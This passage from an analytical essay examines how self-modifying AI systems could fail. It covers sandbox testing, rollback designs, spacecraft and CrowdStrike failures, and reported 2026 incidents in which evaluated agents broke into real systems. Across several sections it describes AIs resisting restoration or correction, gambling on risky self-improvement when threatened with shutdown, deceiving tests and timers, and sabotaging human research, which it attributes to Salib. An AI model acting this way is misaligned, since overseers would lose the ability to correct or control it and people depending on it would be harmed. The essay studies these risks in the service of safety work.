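The original AI might do better to inspect the copy's code or the activity in its neural network than to rely on its behavior. Unlike a human examiner, the original could also compare itself with the copy piece by piece, looking for differences the change should not have caused.

### When the experiment does the damage

An experiment can destroy the agent that runs it. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Cohen, Catt and Hutter studied agents that learn by trying actions and receiving rewards. Some of these agents are guaranteed to eventually perform as well as possible in any environment from a very wide class. They proved that, under an assumption about the real environment, any agent with this guarantee is certain to end up destroyed or incapacitated.

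The guarantee makes the agent reckless. An action that has looked bad so far might be the best one from now on in some environment the agent has to allow for. The agent can rule this out only by continuing to try every action from time to time, so if one of them is fatal, it will eventually take it. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with a weaker guarantee. Cohen and colleagues propose one that explores by letting a more experienced mentor choose its actions and is guaranteed only to do about as well as the mentor.

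A copy in a sandbox avoids this danger because it can try a fatal action without harming the original. But it learns only what the action does in the sandbox. If the system needs to know what a change will do outside, a copy or the original eventually has to act there.

Self-improving robots have to test changed copies of their software early. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares these robots with systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which can easily run candidate programs and restore the old ones. Trying each new version on a robot takes up the robot's time and causes wear, and somebody may have to put objects back before the next attempt. If a trial breaks the gripper, restoring the old software won't repair it.

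The robot's gripper also wears down and its sensors drift as it practises, so a new version may score worse than an old one only because it was tested later. An automatic check that relies on the sensors may also count a light touch as a firm grasp, and the robot will then learn to repeat the mistake. Luo and colleagues mention robots that practise inside a learned model of the world, which avoids wear on the hardware, but the model may also be wrong about what counts as a firm grasp.

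The equivalent danger for software is that a copy under test affects something outside the test. People discussing self-improving AI have long worried that starting such a program for a test might amount to releasing it. One suggestion was to estimate the shortest time in which a program could become dangerous and stop the test before then, for example after 30 minutes if the estimate was 35. One objection was that improvement may come in jumps, so an estimate based on an average program could be far too long for an exceptional one.

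Agents under test reached real systems in 2026. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations' systems during misconfigured security evaluations. The earliest case dated from April. In the same month, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them.

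These evaluations measured skill at breaking into computers, so they were much more likely to end in a real attack than a test of a faster sorting routine would be, and the agents were not testing changes to themselves. But a system checking whether a change had made a copy dangerous would have to give the copy some opportunity to do dangerous things, and may be slow to notice when the copy does them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

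## Undoing a change that went wrong

Any realistic amount of testing will miss some faults. A system can survive one if it can go back to the version it was running before. A change that can reliably be undone is not a first-try change, even if nobody tested it, because the harm from a mistake is limited to what happens before the system goes back.

Going back requires four things:

1. An intact earlier version, including the memory and settings it needs to run.
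2. A detector that notices the damage and that the change did not affect.
3. Something that still works well enough to put the earlier version back.
4. Effects on the outside world that someone can still reverse. Restoring an old program doesn't recall an email that the new one sent.

### Two stored versions and a timer

Engineers have a standard way to update devices that may be hard to reach when something goes wrong. Details vary, but it usually works roughly like this:

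1. The device has two storage areas, A and B. It runs from A and writes the new version into B, so the old version stays intact.
2. It leaves an instruction for the bootloader, the small program that runs first when the power comes on, to try B up to three times.
3. The device restarts. The bootloader subtracts one from the number of tries left and then starts B. It subtracts first because B may crash before anything else can keep count.
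4. A watchdog timer, which is a separate hardware counter, begins to run down. A working program resets it every few seconds. If the program freezes, the counter reaches zero and restarts the device.
5. When B has run properly for a set time, it reports success, and the bootloader uses B from then on.
6. If B uses up its three tries without reporting success, the bootloader goes back to A.

If each try lasts at most a minute, a device whose new version can't start will return to the old one in about three minutes. The procedure doesn't require diagnosing what went wrong. The owner can test it beforehand by installing a version designed to freeze.

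A self-improving system with this design would survive most changes that made it halt. But because the new version reports on its own success, the evaluator with the reversed comparison would start normally, keep resetting the timer and report success. The old version may also be useless if the new one has converted the system's memory into a format the old one can't read, so the system has to save a copy of its memory too.

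### Viking 1

NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when an update cut off its contact with Earth. *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983) gives the official account. The lander's batteries were wearing out, and on 19 November 1982 engineers sent it a new charging routine. The routine overwrote the part of its memory that held the directions for pointing its main antenna at Earth, and the engineers never received the next signal they expected.

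One of the lander's two receivers had already failed, and the other worked only through the main antenna. Any command to correct that antenna therefore had to arrive through it.

The lander also had a kind of watchdog, a program that would start transmitting by itself if about two months passed without a command from Earth. But the engineers had added it in case the remaining receiver failed. Its signal went out through the same antenna, and they heard nothing.

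The team met three of the four requirements but had no working way to restore the old settings. The engineers knew almost at once that something was wrong, and within about a week they found the overwritten memory. They worked out where the antenna would point if it used battery settings as directions, and sent 312 commands in one session in February. Three earlier transmissions had been useless because the team left out a required sequence. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) announced in April that contact was probably impossible, though engineers planned a last attempt in May.

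The diagnosis is not certain. The engineers calculated that a strong signal should have reached the lander even with the antenna pointing the wrong way, so something else may have failed too.

### Mars Global Surveyor

NASA lost another spacecraft, the orbiter Mars Global Surveyor, after operators tried to make its redundant systems match. According to NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), a preliminary report by an internal review board, the orbiter had two control systems that were supposed to hold identical settings. In 2005 operators updated the antenna's emergency direction on each system, but entered it with slightly different precision. The difference was harmless, but when they corrected it in June 2006, they wrote to the wrong memory addresses. This removed the limits on how far the solar panels could turn and corrupted the antenna's emergency direction.

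The error had no visible effect for five months. Then, on 2 November, a routine command drove a solar panel against its physical stop. The fault-protection software classified the panel as stuck and put the orbiter into an emergency position, where sunlight overheated one of its two batteries. The power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging that battery. The other battery could not power the orbiter alone, and both were probably flat within 12 hours.

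Here the detector failed. The bad settings went undetected in June, although a full readout of the memory had revealed the earlier mismatch and another would probably have revealed this error. In November the orbiter's software detected the symptoms but misdiagnosed them twice, and its response caused the damage. NASA's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss* adds that the emergency procedure did not check whether the new position would overheat anything.

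Controllers also lost the means of restoring the settings. A single mistaken update had disabled the detector's safeguards and left the antenna pointing away from Earth, so controllers could neither see the problem nor correct it.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a small configuration file that made computers crash. Microsoft estimated that this affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines (TechRadar, *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*).

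CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. The definition of a new kind of detection rule listed 21 inputs, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never tried to read it. When one of the new rules required a particular value, the program tried to read an input that did not exist. A checker had approved the file because it was also written for 21 inputs.

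CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that the company withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. So a good version existed, and the crashes were obvious. But a computer that already had the bad file had to stay running long enough to download the correction, and the faulty software started early in each boot and could crash it first. The part that failed was again the restorer, because it depended on the machine it was supposed to repair.

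It is unclear how many machines needed repair by hand. CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* described a workaround that someone had to apply to each device. A few days after the outage, the Congressional Research Service (2024) wrote that most customers could get the safe update just by restarting. Stanford University IT's *CrowdStrike Outage* explained that several restarts might be enough and that, if not, a technician could start Windows in a restricted mode and delete the file. By 29 July about 99 per cent of the affected software was online again.

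The two-version design would probably have restored these computers within minutes, if the trial period was long enough for the crash to happen before the new file reported success. It was only after the outage that CrowdStrike promised to test rollback and to release updates gradually, starting with a few machines.

A rollback could not undo some of the harm. GAO's *Cyber Resiliency* (2024) reports that the outage grounded flights and interrupted critical hospital care. A self-improving system could limit such harm by holding back irreversible actions while it tests a new version. For example, the new version could prepare payments without sending them. This would not help if the new version could get around the restriction. Bukatin warns that it may already be too late once a process much more intelligent than existing systems is running with bad properties.

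### A new version that prefers itself

Unlike the spacecraft and the Windows computers, an AI whose goals have changed may prefer to stay as it is.

Suppose an AI makes maps and gives equal weight to accuracy and speed. A faulty change gives speed 90 per cent of the weight. The old version scores 90 for accuracy and 50 for speed, while the new version scores 50 and 80. The old weights give the old version 70 points overall and the new version 65, but the new weights give them 54 and 77. The new version could have a perfect backup and a working way to restore it, compare the two versions correctly by its new weights, and still decide not to restore the old one.

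Changing gradually and keeping regular backups, as people often suggest, gives a self-improving AI good protection against changes that damage its abilities. It doesn't protect the AI's goals if the changed AI alone decides whether to use the backups.

Before the change, the old version could set a timer to restore itself after a day unless the new version passed a test that the old one had written. The old version would then return if the new one had crashed or its goals had changed. But the new version must not be able to stop the timer or pass the test by deception, and a version whose goals include surviving would have a reason to try both.

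An AI whose goals have changed may still have a reason to undo the change. If the mapping AI also had the goal of keeping the weights its designers chose, and the faulty change left that goal alone, it would restore the old weights as soon as it noticed the difference.

### Damage noticed too late

With two storage areas, each update overwrites the older version. If a fault becomes apparent only after two more updates, both stored versions contain it. Mars Global Surveyor's error caused no harm for five months, and an AI might make thousands of changes in that time.

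Keeping every version would solve this, but a system with limited storage can do nearly as well by keeping backups that are roughly 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on changes old. With 21 backups, the oldest would be about a million changes old. If a fault entered 1,000 changes ago, the newest clean backup would be 1,024 changes old. Restoring it would lose everything since the fault, but only about 24 good changes from before it. At worst, the system would lose about as many changes from before the fault as it had made since.

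The system would still have to find out which backups were free of the fault. If every backup made after the fault appeared contains it, the system can test one near the middle of the list, rule out about half of them based on the result, and repeat. Five tests are enough for 21 backups. But the tests have to reveal the fault, and the system may misread the results if the fault has damaged its judgement.

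Unlike a restored phone, a restored AI may also repeat the change that went wrong. It remembers nothing that happened after the backup, including the reason for going back, so if it reasoned its way to the change the first time, it may do so again and repeat the cycle indefinitely. It needs a record that survives the restoration, such as a list of changes it has tried and reversed. But the faulty version may have written part of that record, so the restored version can't assume it is accurate.

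### A detector that changed with everything else

A system that improves all its parts will eventually improve its detector. A detector can miss an error if it shares the assumption that caused it, as CrowdStrike's checker did. A self-improving AI could easily create the same problem by rewriting its planner and its detector together. If it wrongly believed that plans never needed more than 20 steps, the new planner might cut off longer plans and the new detector might accept the shortened plans as complete.

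The system could avoid some of these errors by never changing the planner and the monitor at the same time. The old monitor would check the new planner for a while, and the system would replace the monitor only after the planner had proved reliable. This is slower, and it works only if the old monitor can interpret the new planner's behavior.

Bukatin suggests keeping some copies from older generations running indefinitely without changes, to preserve diversity. These copies could also act as detectors, since later changes would not have affected them. They would judge by the old goals, which is what the mapping AI needs. But they would fall further behind with each generation, and a much more capable version might be able to mislead them.

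### A core that never changes

Another possibility is to keep the bootloader, the timer controls and one version known to work in a core that the system cannot alter, such as memory that the hardware makes impossible to overwrite. No mistake elsewhere in the software could then destroy the system's ability to return to that version.

If the core only restores old versions, it could stay fixed and remain adequate for a long time, at least until the hardware changed, because copying a saved version into place doesn't require understanding it. If the core also judges new versions, keeping it fixed has the same weakness as a protected acceptance check, because the rest of the system will probably outgrow it.

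Even simple settings can go out of date. Protecting Mars Global Surveyor's emergency antenna direction in hardware would have prevented half of the error, but operators had to update that direction occasionally. NASA's board also concluded that the team should have regularly reviewed whether the control settings still suited the ageing spacecraft.

A fixed core also limits how much faster the system can become. If the core does 5 per cent of the work and the system can't speed it up, making everything else infinitely fast would make the whole system only 20 times faster. A core that does 0.1 per cent of the work would allow a 1,000-fold speedup. A small restorer therefore barely limits the system's speed, while a judge that examines every decision could slow it considerably.

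Experiments give only weak evidence about how a fixed part affects improvement. Bukatin describes a program from 2023, the Self-Taught Optimizer, that rewrote itself with suggestions from a language model that never changed. The program got worse with GPT-3.5 but improved with GPT-4, though by less each round until it stopped improving after a few rounds. Bukatin leaves open whether a stronger model would have been enough to keep it improving. The Darwin Gödel Machine made large gains even though its language model also stayed the same.

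Bukatin doubts that anyone can write down the properties a self-modifying system should keep and then leave them fixed. He thinks the system will have to discover and refine them over time, together with the people and other AIs they affect, and he worries that something could corrupt that process. This seems right about goals and standards, but it means that the core must be open to change and that some procedure must approve the changes. That procedure needs protection for the same reasons the core did. A second procedure for approving changes to the first would need protection too, so either some part of the system has to stay fixed or someone outside it has to make the final decision.

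### Repair from outside

Someone outside the system can undo a bad change even if it has damaged the system's judgement or its wish to recover. When an update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI could withdraw it within days because people noticed the problem, the company still had the earlier version, and the model did not control which version ran. A system with such help is not modifying itself unaided, so the argument's conclusion doesn't apply to it.

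Microsoft has since built outside repair into Windows. *Quick Machine Recovery in Windows* explains that after several failed starts, a computer switches to a separate recovery program that connects to Microsoft to look for a fix. But the feature is for known, widespread faults. A self-improving AI may be the only system of its kind, in which case nobody will have seen its fault before or prepared a fix.

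A repairer can still restore a saved version without understanding the fault, but has to notice in time that something is wrong. Human repairers may notice too late. Lenat checked on Eurisko each morning, but an AI that made one change a minute would make 480 changes during an eight-hour night. Damage to its goals might stay hidden for much longer.

Another AI could watch continuously and read every change, but a copy of the system would probably have the same blind spots. An AI from a different developer would be less likely to share them, but it might have different goals. Any AI with the power to replace another's software could also install something other than the old version. The system could reduce that risk by requiring a human and an AI to agree before either could restore anything, though this would slow the response.

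Repairers also need access to the system. A self-improving AI would have good reasons to keep outsiders from altering its code, since an attacker could do as much damage as a bad change, but the same protection can keep repairers out. After the CrowdStrike update, Stanford had to tell people how to recover their encryption keys, because a technician without the key might be unable to reach the faulty file on an encrypted disk.

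## When a system would take the risk, and what failure would mean for people

A system that can't reliably undo a bad change can still decide not to change itself. The right choice depends on how much it would gain from changing and how well it could do without changing.

### A rule for taking the risk

Turchin gives a rule for an AI that wants to take power from humanity. Such an AI will not improve itself if

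p₁ > p₂ × p₃.

Here p₁ is the AI's chance of success if it stays as it is, p₂ is its chance of success after extensive self-improvement, and p₃ is its chance of surviving the improvement. Turchin cites Shulman's *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010) for a more detailed version. The rule applies equally to an AI with a harmless goal.

Suppose an AI is trying to design a vaccine. It has a 50 per cent chance of success as it is and would have a 90 per cent chance after improving itself. It should improve itself only if its chance of surviving the process is above 50/90, or about 56 per cent. If it needs 1,000 changes and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fatal, its chance of survival is 37 per cent and its overall chance of success is 33 per cent, so it should stay as it is. An AI that faced the same risk but started with a 20 per cent chance of success should go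 ahead.

The AI can also stop partway. Suppose it starts with a 10 per cent chance of success, and each change removes 1 per cent of its remaining chance of failure. The early changes are well worth the risk, but each helps less than the last, and after about 230 the next is no longer worth making. If the AI stops there, it has an 80 per cent chance of still working and a 72 per cent chance of success overall. If it made 1,000 changes, its overall chance of success would fall to 37 per cent.

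The rule treats a ruined AI as no worse than one that fails at its task, but an AI whose goals have changed might work against its old ones. If the vaccine AI had a 60 per cent chance of surviving, it would have a 54 per cent chance of success and should improve itself. But if there were also a 10 per cent chance that it would end up doing as much harm as a vaccine would do good, the expected benefit would fall to 44 per cent of the value of a vaccine, and the AI should not change itself.

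p₃ is probably the hardest of the three numbers to estimate, especially without experiments. A blind spot that hides a fatal fault will also make p₃ look higher than it is. The rule can therefore protect an AI only from dangers it already suspects.

### Deadlines and rivals

Suppose the vaccine AI has a 40 per cent chance of surviving its improvements. It should refuse them, because they would give it only a 36 per cent chance of success. Then its developers announce that they will shut it down next week, which cuts its chance of success without the improvements to 5 per cent. It also has less time to check its changes, so its chance of surviving them falls to 20 per cent. The improvements would still give it an 18 per cent chance of success, so the gamble is now worthwhile, even though it has an 80 per cent chance of ruining the AI.

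A very short deadline can have the opposite effect, because an AI gains nothing from an improvement it can't finish in time. Turchin expects an AI under extreme time pressure to postpone radical changes, which take long preparation. He also thinks an AI may make only small, predictable improvements when competing with a rival that isn't improving itself, since the rival can spend all its time on the contest.

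A rival that can improve itself creates a different problem. Suppose two equally capable AIs want the same thing and only one can have it. Each has an 80 per cent chance of surviving an attempt to improve itself, and an improved AI beats an unimproved one 90 per cent of the time. If only one AI survives, it wins. The table shows one AI's chance of winning.

| | Rival stays as it is | Rival improves |
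| --- | --- | --- |
| AI stays as it is | 50% | 28% |
| AI improves | 72% | 48% |

Each AI does better by improving, whatever the other does. But if both improve, each has a 48 per cent chance of winning, instead of the 50 per cent it would have if neither did, and there is a 4 per cent chance that neither survives. Both would still improve if each had only a 65 per cent chance of surviving its own improvement, and the chance of losing both would then be 12 per cent. At 60 per cent, an AI whose rival was improving would do better to wait, because the rival would be fairly likely to destroy itself.

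### Salib's case for declining

Salib argues, in the May 2024 version of his paper, that self-improvement is much less likely than most accounts of AI risk assume. He claims that an AI that could improve itself has the same reasons as people to fear a more capable AI, and that most such AIs will recognise the danger and hold back. He also claims that if each of them wants to hold back, they can probably prevent improvement together.

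He illustrates the first claim with an AI that makes paper clips and builds a more capable successor. If the AI's reward counts only the clips it makes itself, a successor with a copy of that reward will compete with it for steel. The AI could instead connect itself and its successor to the same reward, but they might still learn different goals from it. The first may have learned to value bending metal into clips because bending always earned a reward. The second may discover that casting clips is more efficient and learn to value casting, which would make it a dangerous failure by the first AI's standards.

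Researchers have seen this kind of mistake in a simple game. They rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key, and trained it where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a place with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, although half were useless. An AI might avoid the problem if it could find its real goals in its own network and copy them, but Salib notes that nobody knows how to do this.

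The second claim depends on the order in which an AI acquires three capabilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning an improved version of itself (giving it the goals the original AI wants it to have). Salib considers all six possible orders.

| Order in which the capabilities appear | What the AI does | Danger to people, at first sight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improving, recognising risk, aligning | Improves at first, then pauses until it can align | Moderate |
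| Improving, aligning, recognising risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| Recognising risk, improving, aligning | Waits until it can align | Low |
| Recognising risk, aligning, improving | Waits until it can improve | Low |
| Aligning, recognising risk, improving | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Aligning, improving, recognising risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because easier problems usually get solved first. Most people can understand the danger of a misaligned AI, only a few can improve on the best existing AI, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4 could already explain the danger but was not yet very good at AI research. If alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, as in the last three rows, Salib expects people would soon solve it too.

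He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time when AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". His third claim is that they might get their way. Two AIs in the situation shown in the earlier table could show each other their code to prove that neither planned to improve itself, which people in an arms race cannot do. He also suggests that AIs might sabotage human research to stop people from building something more capable.

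### Objections to Salib's argument

Salib argues that what matters when an AI rewrites itself is whether its goals survive, so philosophical questions about identity can be set aside. An AI that values bending metal has a reason to reject a change that would make it value casting, even if it would regard the result as itself.

That reply assumes that the AI foresees what a change will do and judges it by its present goals, as Everitt and colleagues' "realistic" agent does. Hao and Ho's experiments suggest that a real model's choice may depend instead on what it has learned to count as itself.

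Some systems may not see the danger. Salib answers that an AI needs some understanding of its own goals to improve itself deliberately, and that this understanding is enough for it to recognise the risk. But understanding the general argument for AI risk is much easier than noticing that a particular edit is dangerous. A programmer who knows that bugs can be disastrous may still miss one in her own code.

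Salib also excludes tool-like systems that have no model of their own goals, though he calls their use in AI research a serious danger. The exclusion makes sense because he is answering a theory about rational agents. But the first-try argument also applies to tool-like systems, and they may be the most likely to damage themselves. Eurisko, for example, rewrote its own control code with no model of the harm this could cause.

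Finally, developers may order an AI to improve itself, whatever it would prefer. Salib doesn't address this directly, but he concedes that people could push AI beyond human ability without its help, and his suggestion about sabotage implies that AIs might resist. So far, developers seem to be succeeding. Ren and colleagues report that self-improving agents are moving from research prototypes into deployed systems, and Anthropic has Claude leading some of its AI research. This suggests that Salib's predicted pause depends on AIs being willing and able to refuse. It doesn't refute him, because he was describing AIs that pursue goals of their own.

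Salib's argument is also in tension with Turchin's rule. Salib says that AIs have an extra reason to hold back human research, because developers stop running old models when they have better ones. But an AI that expects to be replaced has a deadline, which can make a risky improvement worthwhile.

### The drive to improve

Omohundro comes close to the opposite view in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argues that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design will tend to improve themselves unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. He explained in a talk, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), that a better algorithm or a faster way of learning will help a system for the rest of its existence, whatever its goal.

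He thought trying to prevent this was hopeless. If designers blocked an AI's access to its own code, it would treat the barrier as one more problem to solve. If they made it feel revulsion at changing its code, it might build another program to do the work, or add a new layer on top of its code and change only that.

But Omohundro also saw that a change that subtly altered a system's goals could make it behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. For example, an agent that loved books might acquire the goal of burning them. He therefore expected AIs to study themselves in detail and think very carefully before making any change.

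Suppose a change would make a system 1 per cent more productive forever but has a probability p of destroying it. Its expected output would be 1.01 × (1 − p) times what it would have been without the change, so the change is worth making only if p is below about 1 per cent. This limit is the same whether the system expects to run for a year or a million years, because a longer future increases the possible gain and the possible loss by the same factor. But a long future does justify spending far more time checking the change first.

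Omohundro and Salib therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both expect an AI to protect its goals and to weigh the risk of changing them. Omohundro seems to assume that careful self-study will make the risk acceptable, while Salib doubts this for systems like today's neural networks. Salib's view seems more accurate for retraining or building a successor, and Omohundro's for changes that an AI could prove correct, such as a faster sorting routine.

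### Idealised agents that can be destroyed

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied theoretical agents with unlimited computing power. They had found in an earlier paper that an agent able to modify itself becomes mortal, meaning it can change its code so much that it no longer pursues its goal. In the later paper, the agent's environment could also read and overwrite its code.

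Ring and Orseau gave their agents a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent choose what it perceives. An agent that seeks reward will eventually use the box to show itself the maximum reward at every step. After that, the main thing it has to lose is the code that keeps the box set this way. In a simple case, the only alternative to the agent's own code is that of a "simpleton", which always does the same thing and sets the box to show nothing. Ring and Orseau argued that the reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its original code.

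An agent with that goal would reject even an improvement, because its code would no longer be the original. But reward-seeking AIs may still improve themselves. The simple case contains no improved version, and an agent with unlimited computing power has little to gain from one, whereas a real AI might have to become more capable to protect its reward.

Ring and Orseau also argued that a survival-seeking agent may stop exploring. Suppose the environment deletes the agent's code for one step whenever it takes a certain action. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it will never take that action again, so it won't find out if the danger later disappears. An AI that was too cautious about changing itself could miss safe improvements in the same way.

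Whether an agent avoids destruction may depend on how its designers set its rewards. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows that idealised agents avoid death if their rewards are positive and seek it if they are negative. This is because a dead agent receives a reward of zero, which is worse than a positive reward but better than a negative one. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself. According to the paper, such an agent would also be a safety risk, and it would be hard to give it a relatively safe way to destroy itself.

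An agent that survives a possible danger becomes more confident that its surroundings are safe. Similarly, an AI that has survived many changes to itself might grow bolder, even if those changes did damage it failed to notice.

### Secure and threatened systems

Turchin's rule helps explain why he expects an AI to prefer gradual changes unless something threatens it. A secure AI already has a good chance of success and has time to test, while a threatened one has less to lose and may have to adopt large changes after little testing.

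Turchin expects AIs to take the most risks when they are only slightly more capable than people and are still confined or in hiding. He thinks many of them will fail during a series of radical changes. But a confined AI may be unable to reach its own code or get better hardware. He suggests it would do better to develop new rules for its own thinking, as Eurisko did, because these need less testing.

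A threat could even give an AI a reason to change its goals. Omohundro credits Shulman with the example of an AI that adds a desire for revenge to its goals and shows the change to an opponent. The opponent knows that the AI will retaliate even when doing so leaves the AI worse off, which gives the opponent a reason not to attack.

Developers who threaten to shut down a self-modifying AI may therefore make it more dangerous. They could remove its access to its own code before announcing a shutdown. They could also give it less reason to gamble. Shulman argues that how likely an AI is to be aggressive depends on how much it expects to gain from cooperation compared with conflict. A believable promise to preserve the AI, or to keep pursuing its harmless goals, would give it better prospects if it didn't try to improve itself.

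### A system that merely stops

If an AI on an isolated machine damages itself and halts, its developers lose some work. This is the most reassuring form of the first-try argument for people who worry that an AI will improve itself beyond their control, because a halted AI can't act. If self-improvement usually ended this way, a rapid series of improvements would be less likely.

But the developers can start the AI again. If each attempt had only a 1 per cent chance of getting through the changes without halting, 300 attempts would give a 95 per cent chance that at least one did. Between attempts, people can also find and correct the fault, even if the AI cannot. So the danger of halting is more likely to delay a determined laboratory than to stop it.

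### A system that stops after people depend on it

The same failure could kill people if the AI were running a hospital network or an electricity grid. The harm would depend on how quickly someone else could take over. The CrowdStrike outage disrupted hospitals even though the company withdrew the faulty file quickly. Recovery would take far longer if the staff who once did the work had left and nobody had kept an older version of the AI.

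A good record could encourage this dependence. An AI that makes one change an hour, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being fatal, has about an 8 per cent chance of fatal damage each year. It would probably run for several years without trouble, and people might take that as a reason to get rid of the backup.

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger consider the extreme case of an AI that halts after taking charge of the world. They point out that an AI could cause a catastrophe by doing nothing, for example by no longer preventing some other disaster. They think researchers have neglected this risk, but they also call it improbable. They expect the overall danger from AI to peak earlier, between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one gains global power.

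### A system that keeps its abilities and loses its goals

Suppose an AI distributes medicine among hospitals, and a faulty change makes it value the number of deliveries instead of the number of patients treated. It still plans routes expertly, but now it sends many small parcels to nearby hospitals and leaves distant ones short. Because a correction would mean fewer deliveries, it has a reason to stop people from correcting it, and it can use all its old skill to do so.

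On this argument, if an AI makes a mistake when it modifies itself, the AI now running is no longer the one its developers tested, even if they gave it the right goals and tested it thoroughly. The more capable it was before the mistake, the more harm it can do afterwards.

The tendency of damaged systems to halt does not protect people against this. Suppose one change in 1,000 is fatal, and nine in ten fatal changes halt the AI while the tenth alters its goals. After 1,000 changes, the AI has about a 41 per cent chance of still running. If it is, there is about a 10 per cent chance that its goals have changed. A laboratory that made ten attempts would almost certainly end up with at least one running AI, but each running AI would still have about a 10 per cent chance of having altered goals.

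People also have more reason than the AI to care which kind of failure occurs. Suppose the AI must choose between two equally useful changes, one with a 5 per cent chance of making it halt and the other with a 4 per cent chance of altering its goals. If it counts both failures simply as not achieving its goal, it will choose the second, though most people would probably prefer the first.
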